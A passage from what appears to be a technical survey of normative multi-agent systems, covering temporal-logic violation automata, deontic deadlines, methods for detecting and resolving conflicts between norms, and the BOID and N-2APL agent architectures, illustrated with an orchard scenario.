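| Pending | neither c nor t | Pending |
| Pending | c without t | Idle |
| Pending | t, with or without c | Violated |
| Violated | anything | Violated |

(The table leaves out a few inputs that this timer rules out, such as t at the very step when the duty begins.)

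To keep the traces short, suppose the limit is three steps instead of 20. The river passes 30% at step 1, so the designer makes t true at step 4. Each cell gives the input and the resulting state.

| Step | Compliant run | Violating run | Finished exactly at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – : idle | – : idle | – : idle |
| 1 | d : pending | d : pending | d : pending |
| 2 | d : pending | d : pending | d : pending |
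| 3 | c : idle | d : pending | d : pending |
| 4 | – : idle | d, t : violated | c, t : violated |

In the last column, the automaton registers a violation even though agent 1 finished within three steps. The formula "¬c until t" requires c to be false only at the steps before t, so cleaning at step 4 comes too late to make the formula false. The designer can correct this by making t true at step 5, the first step that is actually late, or by changing the formula to "¬c until (t ∧ ¬c)". Maintenance obligations, by contrast, also cover the deadline step. Agent 2 must still be out of the river at the step when agent 1 finishes, since a failure at that step also makes "¬t until ¬a" true.

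The automaton also gives a learning agent information it would otherwise lack. A policy chooses an action from the current state, and a dirty river does not show how long the duty has been pending. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) therefore uses an extended MDP, in which each state combines an environment state with the current state of every automaton. This can greatly increase the number of states. Ten norms with three automaton states each can multiply it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Time limits increase it further because the environment's state has to include the timer's reading. If an automaton counted the 20 steps itself instead, it would need 22 states rather than three.

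### Counting repeated violations

The "violated" state is a sink, meaning no input leads out of it. This is correct for the formula, because once an agent has violated a norm, it remains true that it did. But the automaton can't distinguish one violation from ten, and if the designer attaches a penalty to the final state, the agent keeps being penalized after it has stopped doing anything wrong. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan address both problems by resetting the automaton whenever it would enter a final state.

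For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state. This reset affected the merchant's behaviour in another test, where one norm required it to avoid dangerous areas and a contrary-to-duty norm required it to surrender its goods if bandits attacked it there. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area but could avoid a second, which it did. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset it would not have avoided the second area, because it would have faced the same punishment either way.

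In the orchard, the number of violations depends on whether the timer restarts after each one, and the norm's wording does not settle whether it should. Suppose the river is dirty from the start of a 1,000-step run and agent 1 never cleans it. After the first violation, the automaton returns to "idle", finds the river still dirty and registers a new duty. If the timer also restarts, agent 1 commits about 45 violations, one every 22 steps. If t instead stays true until somebody cleans the river, every late step is a violation and the total is about 980.

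*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) explains that maintenance obligations need a different reset because an agent can violate one several times while it remains in force. After each violation, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before. If agent 1 starts cleaning at step 2 and finishes at step 9, and agent 2 is in the river at steps 4, 5 and 6, the automaton returns to "in force" each time and counts three violations. If it returned to "idle" instead, the obligation would end at step 4, because agent 1 starts cleaning only once, and agent 2 could stay in the river with only one violation counted.

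This rule can miscount violations when the duty starts or ends. If agent 2 is already in the river at step 2, the state before the violation is "idle", so the automaton returns to "idle" and misses later violations. If agent 2 is in the river at step 9, the automaton returns to "in force" just as the duty should end, and keeps counting violations. The designer can avoid both errors by labelling every step at which agent 1 cleans and making the norm a punctual obligation to stay out of the river at those steps.

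### Governatori's objection

All these formulas describe violations. None of them is itself an obligation, and Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unable to express one. His target is the practice of writing norms as temporal formulas and calling a run compliant if all the formulas are true of it. The argument has five premises:

1. An agent can violate a norm without any inconsistency, and some violations can be compensated. A run with a compensated violation is still legal, though less than ideal.
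2. A formalism for real norms has to cover permissions, because these help to determine which prohibitions are in force.
3. The natural LTL version of a prohibition on a is "always ¬a".
4. If a permission is the absence of a prohibition, its LTL version is "not always ¬a", which is equivalent to "eventually a".
5. With these translations, there is a run of which all the formulas are true although the agent has broken the law.

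The fifth premise rests on a fictional privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information before looking at it excuses the offence. It also forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. The destruction excuses only the collection of personal information, which the company never had permission for, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed.

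His translation has four parts:

- *If there is no order, the company never collects personal information, or it does so and later destroys it.* This is true, because the company destroyed it.
- *order → eventually personal.* This is true, because there is no order.
- *always ¬personal → always ¬medical.* This is true, because the company did collect personal information, so the condition is false.
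- *eventually personal → eventually medical.* This is true, because the company collected both.

The formulas therefore classify an illegal run as compliant. Governatori attributes this to the compensated violation. A run with a compensated violation is still legal in a sense, so if whatever happens in some legal run is permitted, the violation is permitted too. He conjectures that other logics that define permission this way have the same problem. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) raise a similar objection to tools that use temporal logic to check business processes.

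As Governatori acknowledges, his example refutes one translation and not LTL as a whole. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof of the general claim:

1. Suppose that a formula φ states the obligation O(p|q) and is true of exactly the runs that comply with it.
2. Take any run that complies. φ is true of this run.
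3. ¬φ should then state that p is not obligatory when q holds. This is a permission, and no run can violate a permission, so ¬φ is true of every run.
4. Both φ and ¬φ are true of the run from step 2, which is impossible.

A defender of LTL could reject the third step by requiring truth to match compliance only for obligations, not for their negations. But then negating an obligation would not produce a permission, which it does in deontic logic, and φ would only identify the compliant runs.

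### Describing violations instead

Picking out runs is enough for many purposes, and this is the reply that Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, make. They agree that "always" does not mean "obligatory" and that "eventually" does not mean "permitted", but they see this as a fault in the translation. For the privacy act, they sort every possible run into one of three classes:

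- *Fully compliant:* always (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)).
- *Weakly compliant:* the company collects personal information without an order at least once, destroys information after every such collection, and never collects medical information without an order.
- *Violating:* eventually (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬eventually destroyed))).

The company's run falls into the third class, because it collected medical information without an order at step 1. The paradox disappears.

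The formulas show a drawback of this reply. The act refers to whoever is *permitted* to collect personal information, but the formulas refer only to a court order, so someone had to work out beforehand that the two coincide. Governatori had anticipated this move and called it useless, because people must first do all the reasoning about which norms apply and which runs violate them, and a checker that then confirms the result adds nothing.

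A program can do much of the reasoning needed to express norms in linear temporal logic (LTL). Neufeld and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes norms written in a defeasible deontic logic and runs a theorem prover on every possible combination of labels. It collects the combinations in which some duty is unfulfilled and outputs a formula requiring the agent to always avoid them. With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations to check, but the program does this only once, before training. The method still needs the logic of norms to determine what the agent must avoid, and it uses LTL to express the result.

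LTL cannot let one rule override another, so the designer also has to write exceptions into a norm's conditions. For example, a general duty to do p and a permission not to do p when q holds become the single duty O(p|¬q). If the designer later adds another exception, they have to change the condition again.

Contrary-to-duty obligations work less well when one formula covers a whole norm base. If the formula requires full compliance, the agent must never break its first duty, so the second never comes into force and deleting it makes no difference. If the formula requires only weak compliance, deleting the first duty makes no difference in most cases. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni tried both with the merchant that should avoid danger and, if it fails, bargain with bandits. Under the strict formula, the merchant could not leave home because every way out led into a dangerous area. Under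 the weak formula, its best route went through both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one of them. Giving each norm its own violation specification solves this problem, because the agent can then break the first duty and still have a reason to fulfil the second.

This version labelled only states, which also made norms about actions difficult to express. To forbid cutting wood, the formula forbade moving from a state with a tree to a state with wood. This would also have stopped the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood was already lying. Later versions let the labels depend on the agent's action as well, so a formula can mention "cut" directly.

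### Duties that outlast their deadlines

A violation specification is true once agent 1 misses the deadline, but it does not specify whether agent 1 must still clean the river. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, consider this question the main omission in earlier work on deadlines. A customer who misses the due date on an invoice still has to pay, but a baker who fails to deliver a wedding cake on time does not have to deliver it afterwards, because the guests no longer need it.

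Their logic attaches times to defeasible rules. For an invoice payable within 30 days, three rules are enough:

- *Start.* If the customer receives the invoice on day x, the customer has a duty to pay from day x onwards, with no end date.
- *End.* If the customer has the duty and pays on day y, the duty does not hold on day y + 1.
- *Violation.* If the duty still holds on day x + 31, there is a violation.

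The rule that ends the duty is a defeater, so it only blocks the conclusion that the duty continues. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty ends on day 21 and the violation rule never applies. If the customer doesn't pay, a violation occurs on day 31 and the duty continues. Another rule can then add a duty to pay a fine. For the wedding cake, the designer changes only the starting rule, so that the duty holds from the order until the wedding and then lapses.

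These rules treat the boundary case as LTLf does. Payment ends the duty only on the following day, so a customer who pays on day 31 still has the duty that day and violates it. A customer who pays on day 30 is on time, because the invoice rule tests for a violation on day 31 rather than day 30.

Persistence is one of four features that Governatori and colleagues use to classify deadlines. The others are whether the norm is an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achieving or maintaining something, and whether it carries an explicit sanction. They reject seven of the 16 combinations as senseless. For example, a maintenance obligation cannot persist after its deadline, because the deadline is by definition when it ends. The remaining nine include permissions that expire, such as a customer's right to return a product within 30 days. *Time and Compensation Mechanisms in Checking Legal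 Compliance* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019) adds time to a related logic that can also represent chains of duties, in which each duty compensates for a violation of the one before.

By this classification, the reset rule for achievement obligations treats every missed duty like the wedding cake. The automaton returns to "idle", and the duty ends unless something triggers it again. This does little harm for the cleaning norm, since a dirty river triggers a new duty at the next step. It matters more for compensation. If agent 2 must hand over an apple within ten steps of a theft and fails to do so, it then owes nothing, because the theft was a single event and does not trigger the duty again. The designer could instead reset the automaton to "pending", so that agent 2 still owes the apple, but further delay would not count as a violation without a new deadline.

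## Conflicts between norms and rules for settling them

Norms conflict in a given state if the agent can still comply with each of them separately, but no run it can bring about from that state complies with all of them. A norm that the agent could not comply with even on its own is impossible, not conflicting. In standard deontic logic, a conflict produces a contradiction, so designers who expect conflicts need another way to settle them.

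The word "conflict" can refer to this problem or to two neighbouring ones:

- *Norm against norm.* The river is more than 30% dirty, so agent 1 must clean it, but another norm bans everyone from the water. Agent 1 will violate a norm whatever it does.
- *Norm against goal.* Agent 2 would earn more by stealing the apple at the boundary. It can comply with every norm, but at a cost to itself.
- *One agent's norm against another's.* Agent 1 must close the river's sluice gate before sunset, and agent 2 must keep it open until after sunset. Each could comply if the other gave way, but no joint policy complies with both norms.

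How an agent weighs a norm against its goals depends on its planner. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, describes the BOID architecture (beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires), which ranks obligations and desires by type of agent. A "selfish" agent puts its desires above its obligations, and a "social" agent does the reverse. Conflicts between the duties of different agents are easy to miss, because a program that checks each agent's norm base separately does not detect them.

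### Direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) divides conflicts between norms into three forms, building on a 1958 classification by the legal philosopher Alf Ross. In each form, the conditions of the two norms overlap and their verdicts are inconsistent. The forms differ in how the behaviours governed by the two norms are related.

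| Form | Relation between the behaviours | Orchard example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | Agent 1 must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. Agent 1 must not clean the river after sunset. |
| Indirect | One is a special case of the other | Agent 1 must clean the river. Nobody may enter the river. |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither includes the other | Agent 2 may pick any ripe apple. Agent 2 must not pick in agent 1's plot. |

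The direct conflict arises only when the river is dirty after sunset. The indirect conflict exists because cleaning the river is one way of entering it. In the last row, the norms disagree about ripe apples in agent 1's plot and about nothing else. (Many papers, including the survey, use "indirect" more broadly, for any conflict that a program can find only with knowledge of the environment.)

In the last row, agent 2 can obey the prohibition by leaving the permission unused, so the two norms do not conflict in the strict sense. Santos and colleagues report that some researchers call this a deontic inconsistency and reserve "conflict" for an obligation that clashes with a prohibition. A designer still has to settle the inconsistency, because a monitor needs a rule for whether to punish agent 2 for picking a ripe apple in agent 1's plot.

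Conflicts can also involve more than two norms. Suppose agent 1 must clean the river, must not enter it alone, and must not enter it with another agent. It can comply with any two of these norms but not with all three. All the detection methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed compare norms in pairs, so they would miss this conflict. Checking every combination takes a lot of computation, because twenty norms form 190 pairs but more than a million subsets.

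### Detecting conflicts

Some conflicts are visible in the text of the norms. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give a test that a program can run without simulating anything. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if three conditions hold:

1. Both norms can apply to the same agent, role and action.
2. Some values satisfy the limits stated in both norms.
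3. The periods in which the norms are active overlap.

In one example, a norm obliges an agent to place a sensor in columns 10 to 50 and rows 5 to 45 of a grid. Another norm prohibits placing it in columns 5 to 60 and rows 15 to 40. The areas overlap in columns 10 to 50 and rows 15 to 40, so the test detects a conflict.

But an overlap doesn't always prevent compliance. The same paper defines compliance so that a single action within an obligation's scope fulfills it. The agent could place the sensor at column 20, row 10, and violate neither norm. The test therefore finds every place where two norms conflict, including places that the agent can avoid.

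A program also needs facts about the environment to find the conflict between cleaning the river and staying out of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues supply these as axioms that break an action into parts. In their rescue scenario, a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but helicopters must not fly in bad weather. Under one axiom, evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter and lifting the people out. The program applies the obligation to each part and finds that flying is both obligatory and prohibited. It also tracks duties that one agent delegates to another. If agent 1 could hand the cleaning duty to agent 2, and only agent 2 was banned from the river, the handover would create a conflict.

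The program passes on prohibitions in the same way, which is a mistake. A ban on evacuating the workers would become a ban on gathering intelligence, although a team can gather intelligence without evacuating anyone.

Other conflicts depend on the state of the simulation. Suppose agent 1 must chase any crow out of its plot within five steps. This norm and the cleaning norm concern different actions, and agent 1 can usually comply with both, but not if a crow lands when the agent needs all five of its remaining steps to finish cleaning. To detect this conflict, a program has to search the runs still open to agent 1. Comparing the texts of the two norms is not enough, because the conflict depends on the timer, the distance to the plot and the speed of cleaning.

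Agents' own actions can also create conflicts between norms. Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007), in *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an online market in which a warehouse manager, Rod, is prohibited from delivering anything to a client, Jules. A conflict arises when Jules pays £400 for 350 kg of copper, because the payment obliges Rod to deliver it.

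Gaertner and colleagues show that a program can quickly check one snapshot of such a system and trace the norms that automatically result from it. Ruling out conflicts in advance is much harder, because agents can act in many orders and the program has to consider every state they could reach. They prove this by translating the system into a Petri net, a standard model of processes that run at the same time, and conclude that the system has to settle conflicts while it runs. Checking at design time is still useful for conflicts in the wording. Alcaraz describes a tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from contracts in ordinary language and sorts possible conflicts by type, such as permission against prohibition.

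### Higher authority, later rule, more specific rule

Most of the methods in the survey settle a conflict by ranking the norms. Three legal maxims are the usual basis:

- *Lex superior:* the norm from the higher authority prevails.
- *Lex posterior:* the later norm prevails.
- *Lex specialis:* the more specific norm prevails.

The maxims rank norms by who issued them, when, and what they cover. A program can apply the maxims only if the norm base records these facts.

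The maxims for settling conflicts can also disagree. Suppose the owner of the orchard orders agent 1 at step 0 to clean the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty. At step 100 a foreman, who has less authority, bans everyone from the river. The cleaning duty comes from the higher authority and is more specific, but the ban is later. If the owner had issued both norms, authority would not settle the conflict, and the maxims that favor the more specific norm and the later norm would give opposite answers. A further legal maxim holds that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, so agent 1 would still have to clean.

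A program therefore needs a ranking of the maxims as well as of the norms. One method in the survey applies several criteria in a fixed order. Another, by Şensoy and colleagues, restricts when each maxim applies. It applies the later-rule maxim only when the same authority issued both norms, since the dates of orders from different authorities can be misleading. In the example of the owner and the foreman, this restriction would exclude the only maxim that favours the ban. The method applies the specific-rule maxim only within one organisation, and only when the narrower norm could count as an exception to the broader one.

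Priorities can also come from roles. Cholvy and Cuppens discuss a Christian soldier who must not kill a neighbour but has an order to kill an enemy. Their method ranks the roles, so if "soldier" ranks above "Christian", all of a soldier's norms prevail. They accept that in a moral dilemma the ranking may depend on the individual. This makes the source of the answer clear, but two agents with the same norms may then act differently, and a monitor has to know each agent's ranking.

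Şensoy and colleagues also let an agent look for a plan that ends one of the conflicting norms, so it can sometimes avoid choosing between them. If the ban on entering the river lasts only while a warning flag is up, agent 1 could lower the flag and then clean. The search can take a lot of computation, and the plan may defeat the purpose of the ban, because lowering the flag does not make the water safer.

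### Narrowing a norm's scope

Ranking two norms does not require deleting the lower one. Vasconcelos and colleagues remove only the overlap, an operation they call curtailment. For the sensor, they keep the obligation and narrow the prohibition. The program takes each limit of the obligation, reverses it, and adds it to a separate copy of the prohibition:

| Limit of the obligation | Reversed limit | Resulting prohibition |
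|---|---|---|
| Column at least 10 | Column below 10 | Columns 5 to 9, rows 15 to 40 |
| Column at most 50 | Column above 50 | Columns 51 to 60, rows 15 to 40 |
| Row at least 5 | Row below 5 | None, since the ban covers only rows 15 to 40 |
| Row at most 45 | Row above 45 | None, for the same reason |

Two prohibitions remain, one on each side of the obligation's area. In the orchard, the same operation would still forbid agent 2 from ever entering the river, and forbid agent 1 from entering it whenever it is not cleaning.

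The designer sets these priorities by writing policies. A policy specifies which of two norms to narrow and under what conditions, so it can express the maxims that later rules override earlier ones and that higher authorities override lower ones. If no policy covers a conflict, the program narrows the new norm, so the old norm prevails, contrary to *lex posterior*.

Narrowing can require a lot of computation. If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms, each with c limits, the program may split it into c copies, then split each copy into c more, and so on, up to cⁿ copies. With four limits and ten norms, that is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely in practice. Removing a norm is also slow, because the program has to undo all the narrowing the norm caused. It restores the norm base from before it adopted the norm, then adds all the later norms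 again.

Gaertner and colleagues avoid the copies by attaching a list of exceptions to each prohibition. Adding a norm takes only one pass through the norm base, and when an obligation ends, the program deletes the exception it caused. Their priority rule is also simpler, since obligations always prevail over prohibitions, although a designer could reverse this. A prohibition with no variables, such as a ban on one particular message at one particular time, cannot be narrowed, so the program discards it.

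### A calculus for people who change their minds

The 2024 calculus treats conflict as a result of how people give instructions. Someone says "Do not help me cook" and some weeks later says "Help me cook these vegetables". Olson and colleagues separate what a person has said from what an agent may infer that the person now believes. Three principles, which they derive from standard deontic logic, connect the two:

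- An obligation extends to more general behaviour. If agent 1 must clean the river, it must enter the river.
- A prohibition extends to more specific behaviour. If agent 1 must not enter the river, it must not clean or swim in it.
- If a behaviour is optional, anything more general is not forbidden and anything more specific is not obligatory.

Each inference is defeasible, meaning that a later contradictory statement about a related behaviour can block it, so the sequence of statements matters. Suppose the owner first bans agent 1 from the river and later orders it to clean the river. The cleaning order creates an exception to the ban, so agent 1 must clean the river but still must not swim in it. If the cleaning order comes first, the later ban cancels it completely, and agent 1 must not clean the river.

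Olson and colleagues conclude that *lex specialis*, the principle that the more specific norm prevails, is not needed to settle conflicts between norms. They go through the possible pairings of obligations, prohibitions and optional acts, and find that where the more specific norm prevails regardless of which came first, the two norms did not conflict. For example, "You must cook" and "You must not cook vegetables" are compatible because the listener can cook something else. In the orchard, agent 2 can comply with both a duty to pick an apple and the plot norm by picking in its own plot. Where two norms are inconsistent, the later one prevails.

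The first half of this argument holds as long as agent 2 has an alternative. If its own plot is empty, it can't both pick an apple and stay out of agent 1's plot. The calculus still derives both norms without detecting the conflict, which comes from the state of the orchard and not from the relations between behaviours. A designer would have to add the fact that any apple picked now must come from agent 1's plot.

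The second half depends on the assumption that people mean to cancel earlier instructions when they give conflicting later ones. The proofs don't establish this. They show that the calculus always favours the later statement in a true conflict, which follows from how its inference rules define exceptions. An owner who bans everyone from the river at step 100 may assume that the cleaner is exempt, which is also the assumption behind the legal maxim about later general laws. The calculus also takes all its priorities from the order of one speaker's statements, so it cannot represent the foreman's lower rank.

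Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, adapt the approach for an agent that talks to people. They add a default for acts that nobody has permitted or banned. Sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, are forbidden by default, while harmless acts, such as walking, are allowed. Where the default is prohibition, a permission prevails over a prohibition only if it is the later of the two and the prohibition covers everything the permission covers. If the two norms only partly overlap, the prohibition prevails whichever came first.

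The rules were tested in SocialBot, a dialogue program that stores people's likes and decides whom to tell. In one test, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, tells the program not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. The permission came later, but neither norm includes the other. The permission covers telling anyone about juice, while the ban covers telling Socrates about any drink.

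SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues. The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, so the result shows that the program applies the rules correctly to simple English sentences, but not that users would agree with the rules. The test covered only one kind of action, and the method can't weigh the norms of several people against one another.

SocialBot also treats every obligation as a permission. If a user says "You must share my health conditions with my children", the program may share them when someone asks, but the obligation does not make it share them unprompted. Treated this way, the cleaning norm in the orchard would allow agent 1 to enter the river but would never require it to.

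### Conflict graphs and colouring

In the master's dissertation *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, which appeared online in 2025, Joyce (2020) settles all the conflicts in a norm base together. The dissertation draws on argumentation theory, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments that can attack one another. Joyce treats each norm as an argument, and two conflicting norms attack each other. A conflict graph shows the norms as points and joins each conflicting pair with a line.

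Joyce's example is Andy, a shop worker with six norms:

1. Andy must go to work each weekday.
2. Andy must not disclose confidential information to employees of other companies.
3. Andy may take a day off if he has requested it in advance.
4. Andy must share information about a joint project with a firm called CompanyCorp.
5. Andy must answer the phone immediately when a customer calls.
6. Andy must serve customers at the till from 10:00 to 11:00 each weekday.

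Suppose the designer ranks norm 4 above norm 2 because it is more specific, and norm 6 above norm 5 because the customers at the till arrived first. The method then works as follows:

1. *Draw the graph.* One line joins norms 2 and 4, and another joins norms 5 and 6. Norms 1 and 3 have no line between them, because the permission to take a day off is an exception to the duty to work.
2. *Colour the norms so that no line joins two of the same colour.* Joyce uses an algorithm called DSatur, which starts with the norms that have the fewest colours available and reuses colours where it can. If it starts with norm 2, it can colour norm 2 red, norm 4 blue, norm 5 red and norm 6 blue. Norms 1 and 3 have no conflicts, so they take the first colour, red.
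3. *Score each colour.* A colour gets one point for every conflict in which its norm outranks the other. Blue gets two points, from norms 4 and 6, and red gets none.
4. *Keep the best colour.* Only norms 4 and 6 remain. The basic version of the method stops here, so it drops Andy's duty to go to work although that duty conflicts with nothing.
5. *Complete the set.* The next version adds every norm that does not conflict with those already chosen, which restores norms 1 and 3.
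6. *Narrow the rest.* The most advanced version also brings back norms 2 and 5 with exceptions. Andy must keep information confidential except when he has to share it with CompanyCorp for the joint project, and he must answer the phone except when he has to be at the till.

Norms 1 and 3 survive unchanged because they conflict with no other norm, and norms 4 and 6 because they outrank the norms they conflict with. Norms 2 and 5 survive only in part, and would disappear without the last step.

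A small change in the ranking can make the method give the wrong result. If norm 2 ranks above norm 4 and norm 6 still ranks above norm 5, the method should keep norms 2 and 6, which are compatible. But norm 2 is red and norm 6 is blue, so each colour scores one point. Whichever colour the method keeps, it settles one of the conflicts in favour of the lower-ranked norm. Completing the set does not help, because the missing norm conflicts with one already chosen. If DSatur had coloured norm 6 before norm 5, norms 2 and 6 would both be red and there would be no problem. A designer can prevent this error by splitting the graph into its unconnected parts and settling each part separately.

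Joyce proves that the surviving norms always form an admissible set. In argumentation theory, this means that no member attacks another and that the set attacks each of its attackers. The second condition holds automatically when every attack is mutual, so the proof shows only that no two of the chosen norms conflict. The graph could not represent the conflict among the three norms about entering the river, because no two of them conflict.

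The priorities can come from any scoring function the designer supplies, and Joyce gives versions for all three maxims. These versions need checking before use, because the printed formula for *lex posterior* gives points to the earlier norm, and the one for *lex specialis*, read literally, favors the norm with fewer conditions.

In tests on random graphs of 16 norms, the basic version kept more norms than a method that repeatedly picked a conflict at random and dropped one of its norms. In another test, with 250 trials for each number of conflicts, Joyce scored the surviving norms by how often they outranked dropped ones. Completing the set did not raise this score. The added norms may still matter to Andy, as his duty to go to work shows, but a score based on conflicts does not reflect that.

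Joyce did not test the versions that narrow norms. The dissertation estimates that the most advanced one needs about n³ steps for n norms, but this counts each narrowing as a single step. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that narrowing can make the number of norms grow exponentially.

### Violations that disappear from the record

All these methods give the agent a set of norms it can comply with. The main objection to them is that a dropped norm may still matter. When the program narrows the ban on flying in bad weather, the commander can send a helicopter to the aid workers without violating a norm, even though the weather is as dangerous as before. Vasconcelos and colleagues let an authority punish an agent only when its action falls within the scope of a prohibition, and this flight no longer does. In their scenario this does limited harm, because a human commander compares the narrowed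 norms with other options before acting. A simulated agent that receives only the narrowed norms cannot make this comparison, so it has no warning that the original ban covered the flight.

It seems unfair to blame an agent for a violation it could not avoid, which is a reason to drop one of the conflicting norms. Santos and colleagues give the same reason for resolving conflicts at all. But an agent may be responsible for the conflict. If agent 1 leaves the cleaning until the last five steps and a crow then lands, it could have avoided the problem by starting earlier, and dropping one of its duties at that point rewards the delay.

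An agent could create conflicts on purpose. In the market that Gaertner and colleagues describe, a seller who closes a deal is obliged to deliver, and obligations prevail over prohibitions. A seller prohibited from delivering certain goods could therefore sell them, and the new obligation would override the prohibition. A designer could prevent this by letting prohibitions prevail over obligations that an agent has taken on voluntarily.

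Dropping a norm also removes any contrary-to-duty obligation that depends on it. Suppose the owner orders agent 2 to take an apple from agent 1's plot and test it for disease. If the program narrows the plot norm to allow this, agent 2 does not violate the norm and owes agent 1 nothing, although agent 1 has lost an apple. Joyce compares narrowing to a contrary-to-duty obligation, since both specify what the agent should do when it can't follow some other norm. They differ because narrowing changes the norm so that the agent has not broken it.

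A designer can meet much of the objection by keeping two sets of norms. The agent chooses its actions with the resolved set, and a monitor checks them against the original. Vasconcelos and colleagues' method for removing norms already stores most of what the monitor would need, because it keeps a history with every norm in its original wording. The monitor could then record agent 2's picking as a violation that a higher-ranked duty excused, and agent 2 would still owe agent 1 an apple.

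## Agents that plan with both goals and norms

Even when an agent's norms are consistent with one another, they can conflict with its goals, and the agent must then decide what to do. Most of the foundational designs for agents with both norms and goals extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true of its surroundings, its desires are the states it wants to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

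Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, describe the usual cycle, in which the agent perceives its environment, updates its beliefs, works out which desires it could now achieve, selects some of them and commits to plans for them. The plans come from a library written by a programmer. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold and a list of steps. In the orchard, a ripening apple could trigger the plan "walk to the tree and pick", on condition that the tree is within reach.

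Norms can enter this cycle in three ways:

- *As further goals.* The duty to clean the river gives agent 1 the goal of a clean river, alongside its desire for apples.
- *As filters on plans.* The agent discards every plan that would violate a norm.
- *As reasons to be weighed.* The agent compares what a plan achieves with the norms it violates, and may decide that a violation is worthwhile.

Like regimentation, filters have the drawback that an agent cannot break a norm even for a good reason. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. Agents in NoA, an early architecture, always comply with norms, but they have no goals of their own that a norm could obstruct. A more recent planner removes any action that would cause a conflict between norms, and returns no plan if no actions remain.

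### BOID: selfish and social agents

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) added obligations to the BDI model. A BOID agent has four sets of rules, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, all of the form "if a, then b". It starts from the facts it observes, applies any rule whose condition holds, and adds the conclusion to the facts. New conclusions can trigger further rules, so the agent considers the effects of an action before committing to it. When two rules have contradictory conclusions, it follows the higher-ranked rule. Once no rule adds anything new, the agent passes the resulting goals to a planner.

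Suppose agent 2 is at the boundary near the end of a run, with an apple within reach in agent 1's plot. It has these rules:

| Kind | Rule |
|---|---|
| Desire | If an apple is within reach, pick it. |
| Desire | If you pick an apple, keep it. |
| Desire | If you leave an apple, walk to your own nearest tree. |
| Obligation | If an apple is in the other's plot, leave it. |
| Obligation | If you pick in the other's plot, hand over an apple. |

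A selfish agent puts its desires first, so it adopts the goal of picking the apple, which blocks the obligation to leave it. Picking then triggers both the desire to keep the apple and the obligation to hand one over, and the agent again follows the desire. A social agent ranks obligations first, so it leaves the apple, and this triggers the desire to walk to its own tree. The two agents have the same facts and rules and differ only in how they rank desires and obligations.

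The designer can also rank individual rules. For example, an agent could put the plot norm above all its desires and the compensation duty below them.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, object that the original architecture doesn't represent the reasons for its rankings. In their example, an agent on its way to lunch with a friend sees a drowning child. BOID gives the right answer if the designer ranks the duty to help above the duty to keep the appointment. Their revised version adds rules that start from a purpose, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break a promise, meet the friend", so the agent can compare the purposes. Someone still has to rank saving a life above keeping a promise, but that one ranking can settle many conflicts between more specific rules.

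The revision also addresses wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and has the rule "if I have decaf, decaf is available". If the agent has no other beliefs about the coffee, the original rules let it conclude that decaf is available because it wants some. The revised version treats availability as a requirement the agent has to check.

BOID has influenced later designs more than it has been used in practice. Meneguzzi and colleagues attribute its limited use to a lack of robust implementations, the computation that expressive rules require, and the difficulty of foreseeing how a large set of rules will interact.

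### N-2APL: scheduling duties and goals

BOID selects goals but leaves their timing to the planner. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, present N-2APL, a programming language whose agents also decide which plans they have time for. An agent proceeds in four steps:

1. *Receive the norms.* A program that monitors the agents, called the organisation, sends each agent its obligations and prohibitions. An obligation has a deadline and a sanction for missing it. A prohibition has a sanction that applies each time the agent violates it.
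2. *Rank them.* The agent turns each obligation into a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority depends on how much the agent wants to avoid the sanction, so the agent need not care about the duty itself. Prohibitions get their priorities in the same way, and the agent ranks its own goals on the same scale.
3. *Find plans.* Rules written by the programmer propose a plan for each goal and state how long it takes. Some plans need the agent's full attention, so it can carry out only one of these at a time. The others can run in parallel.
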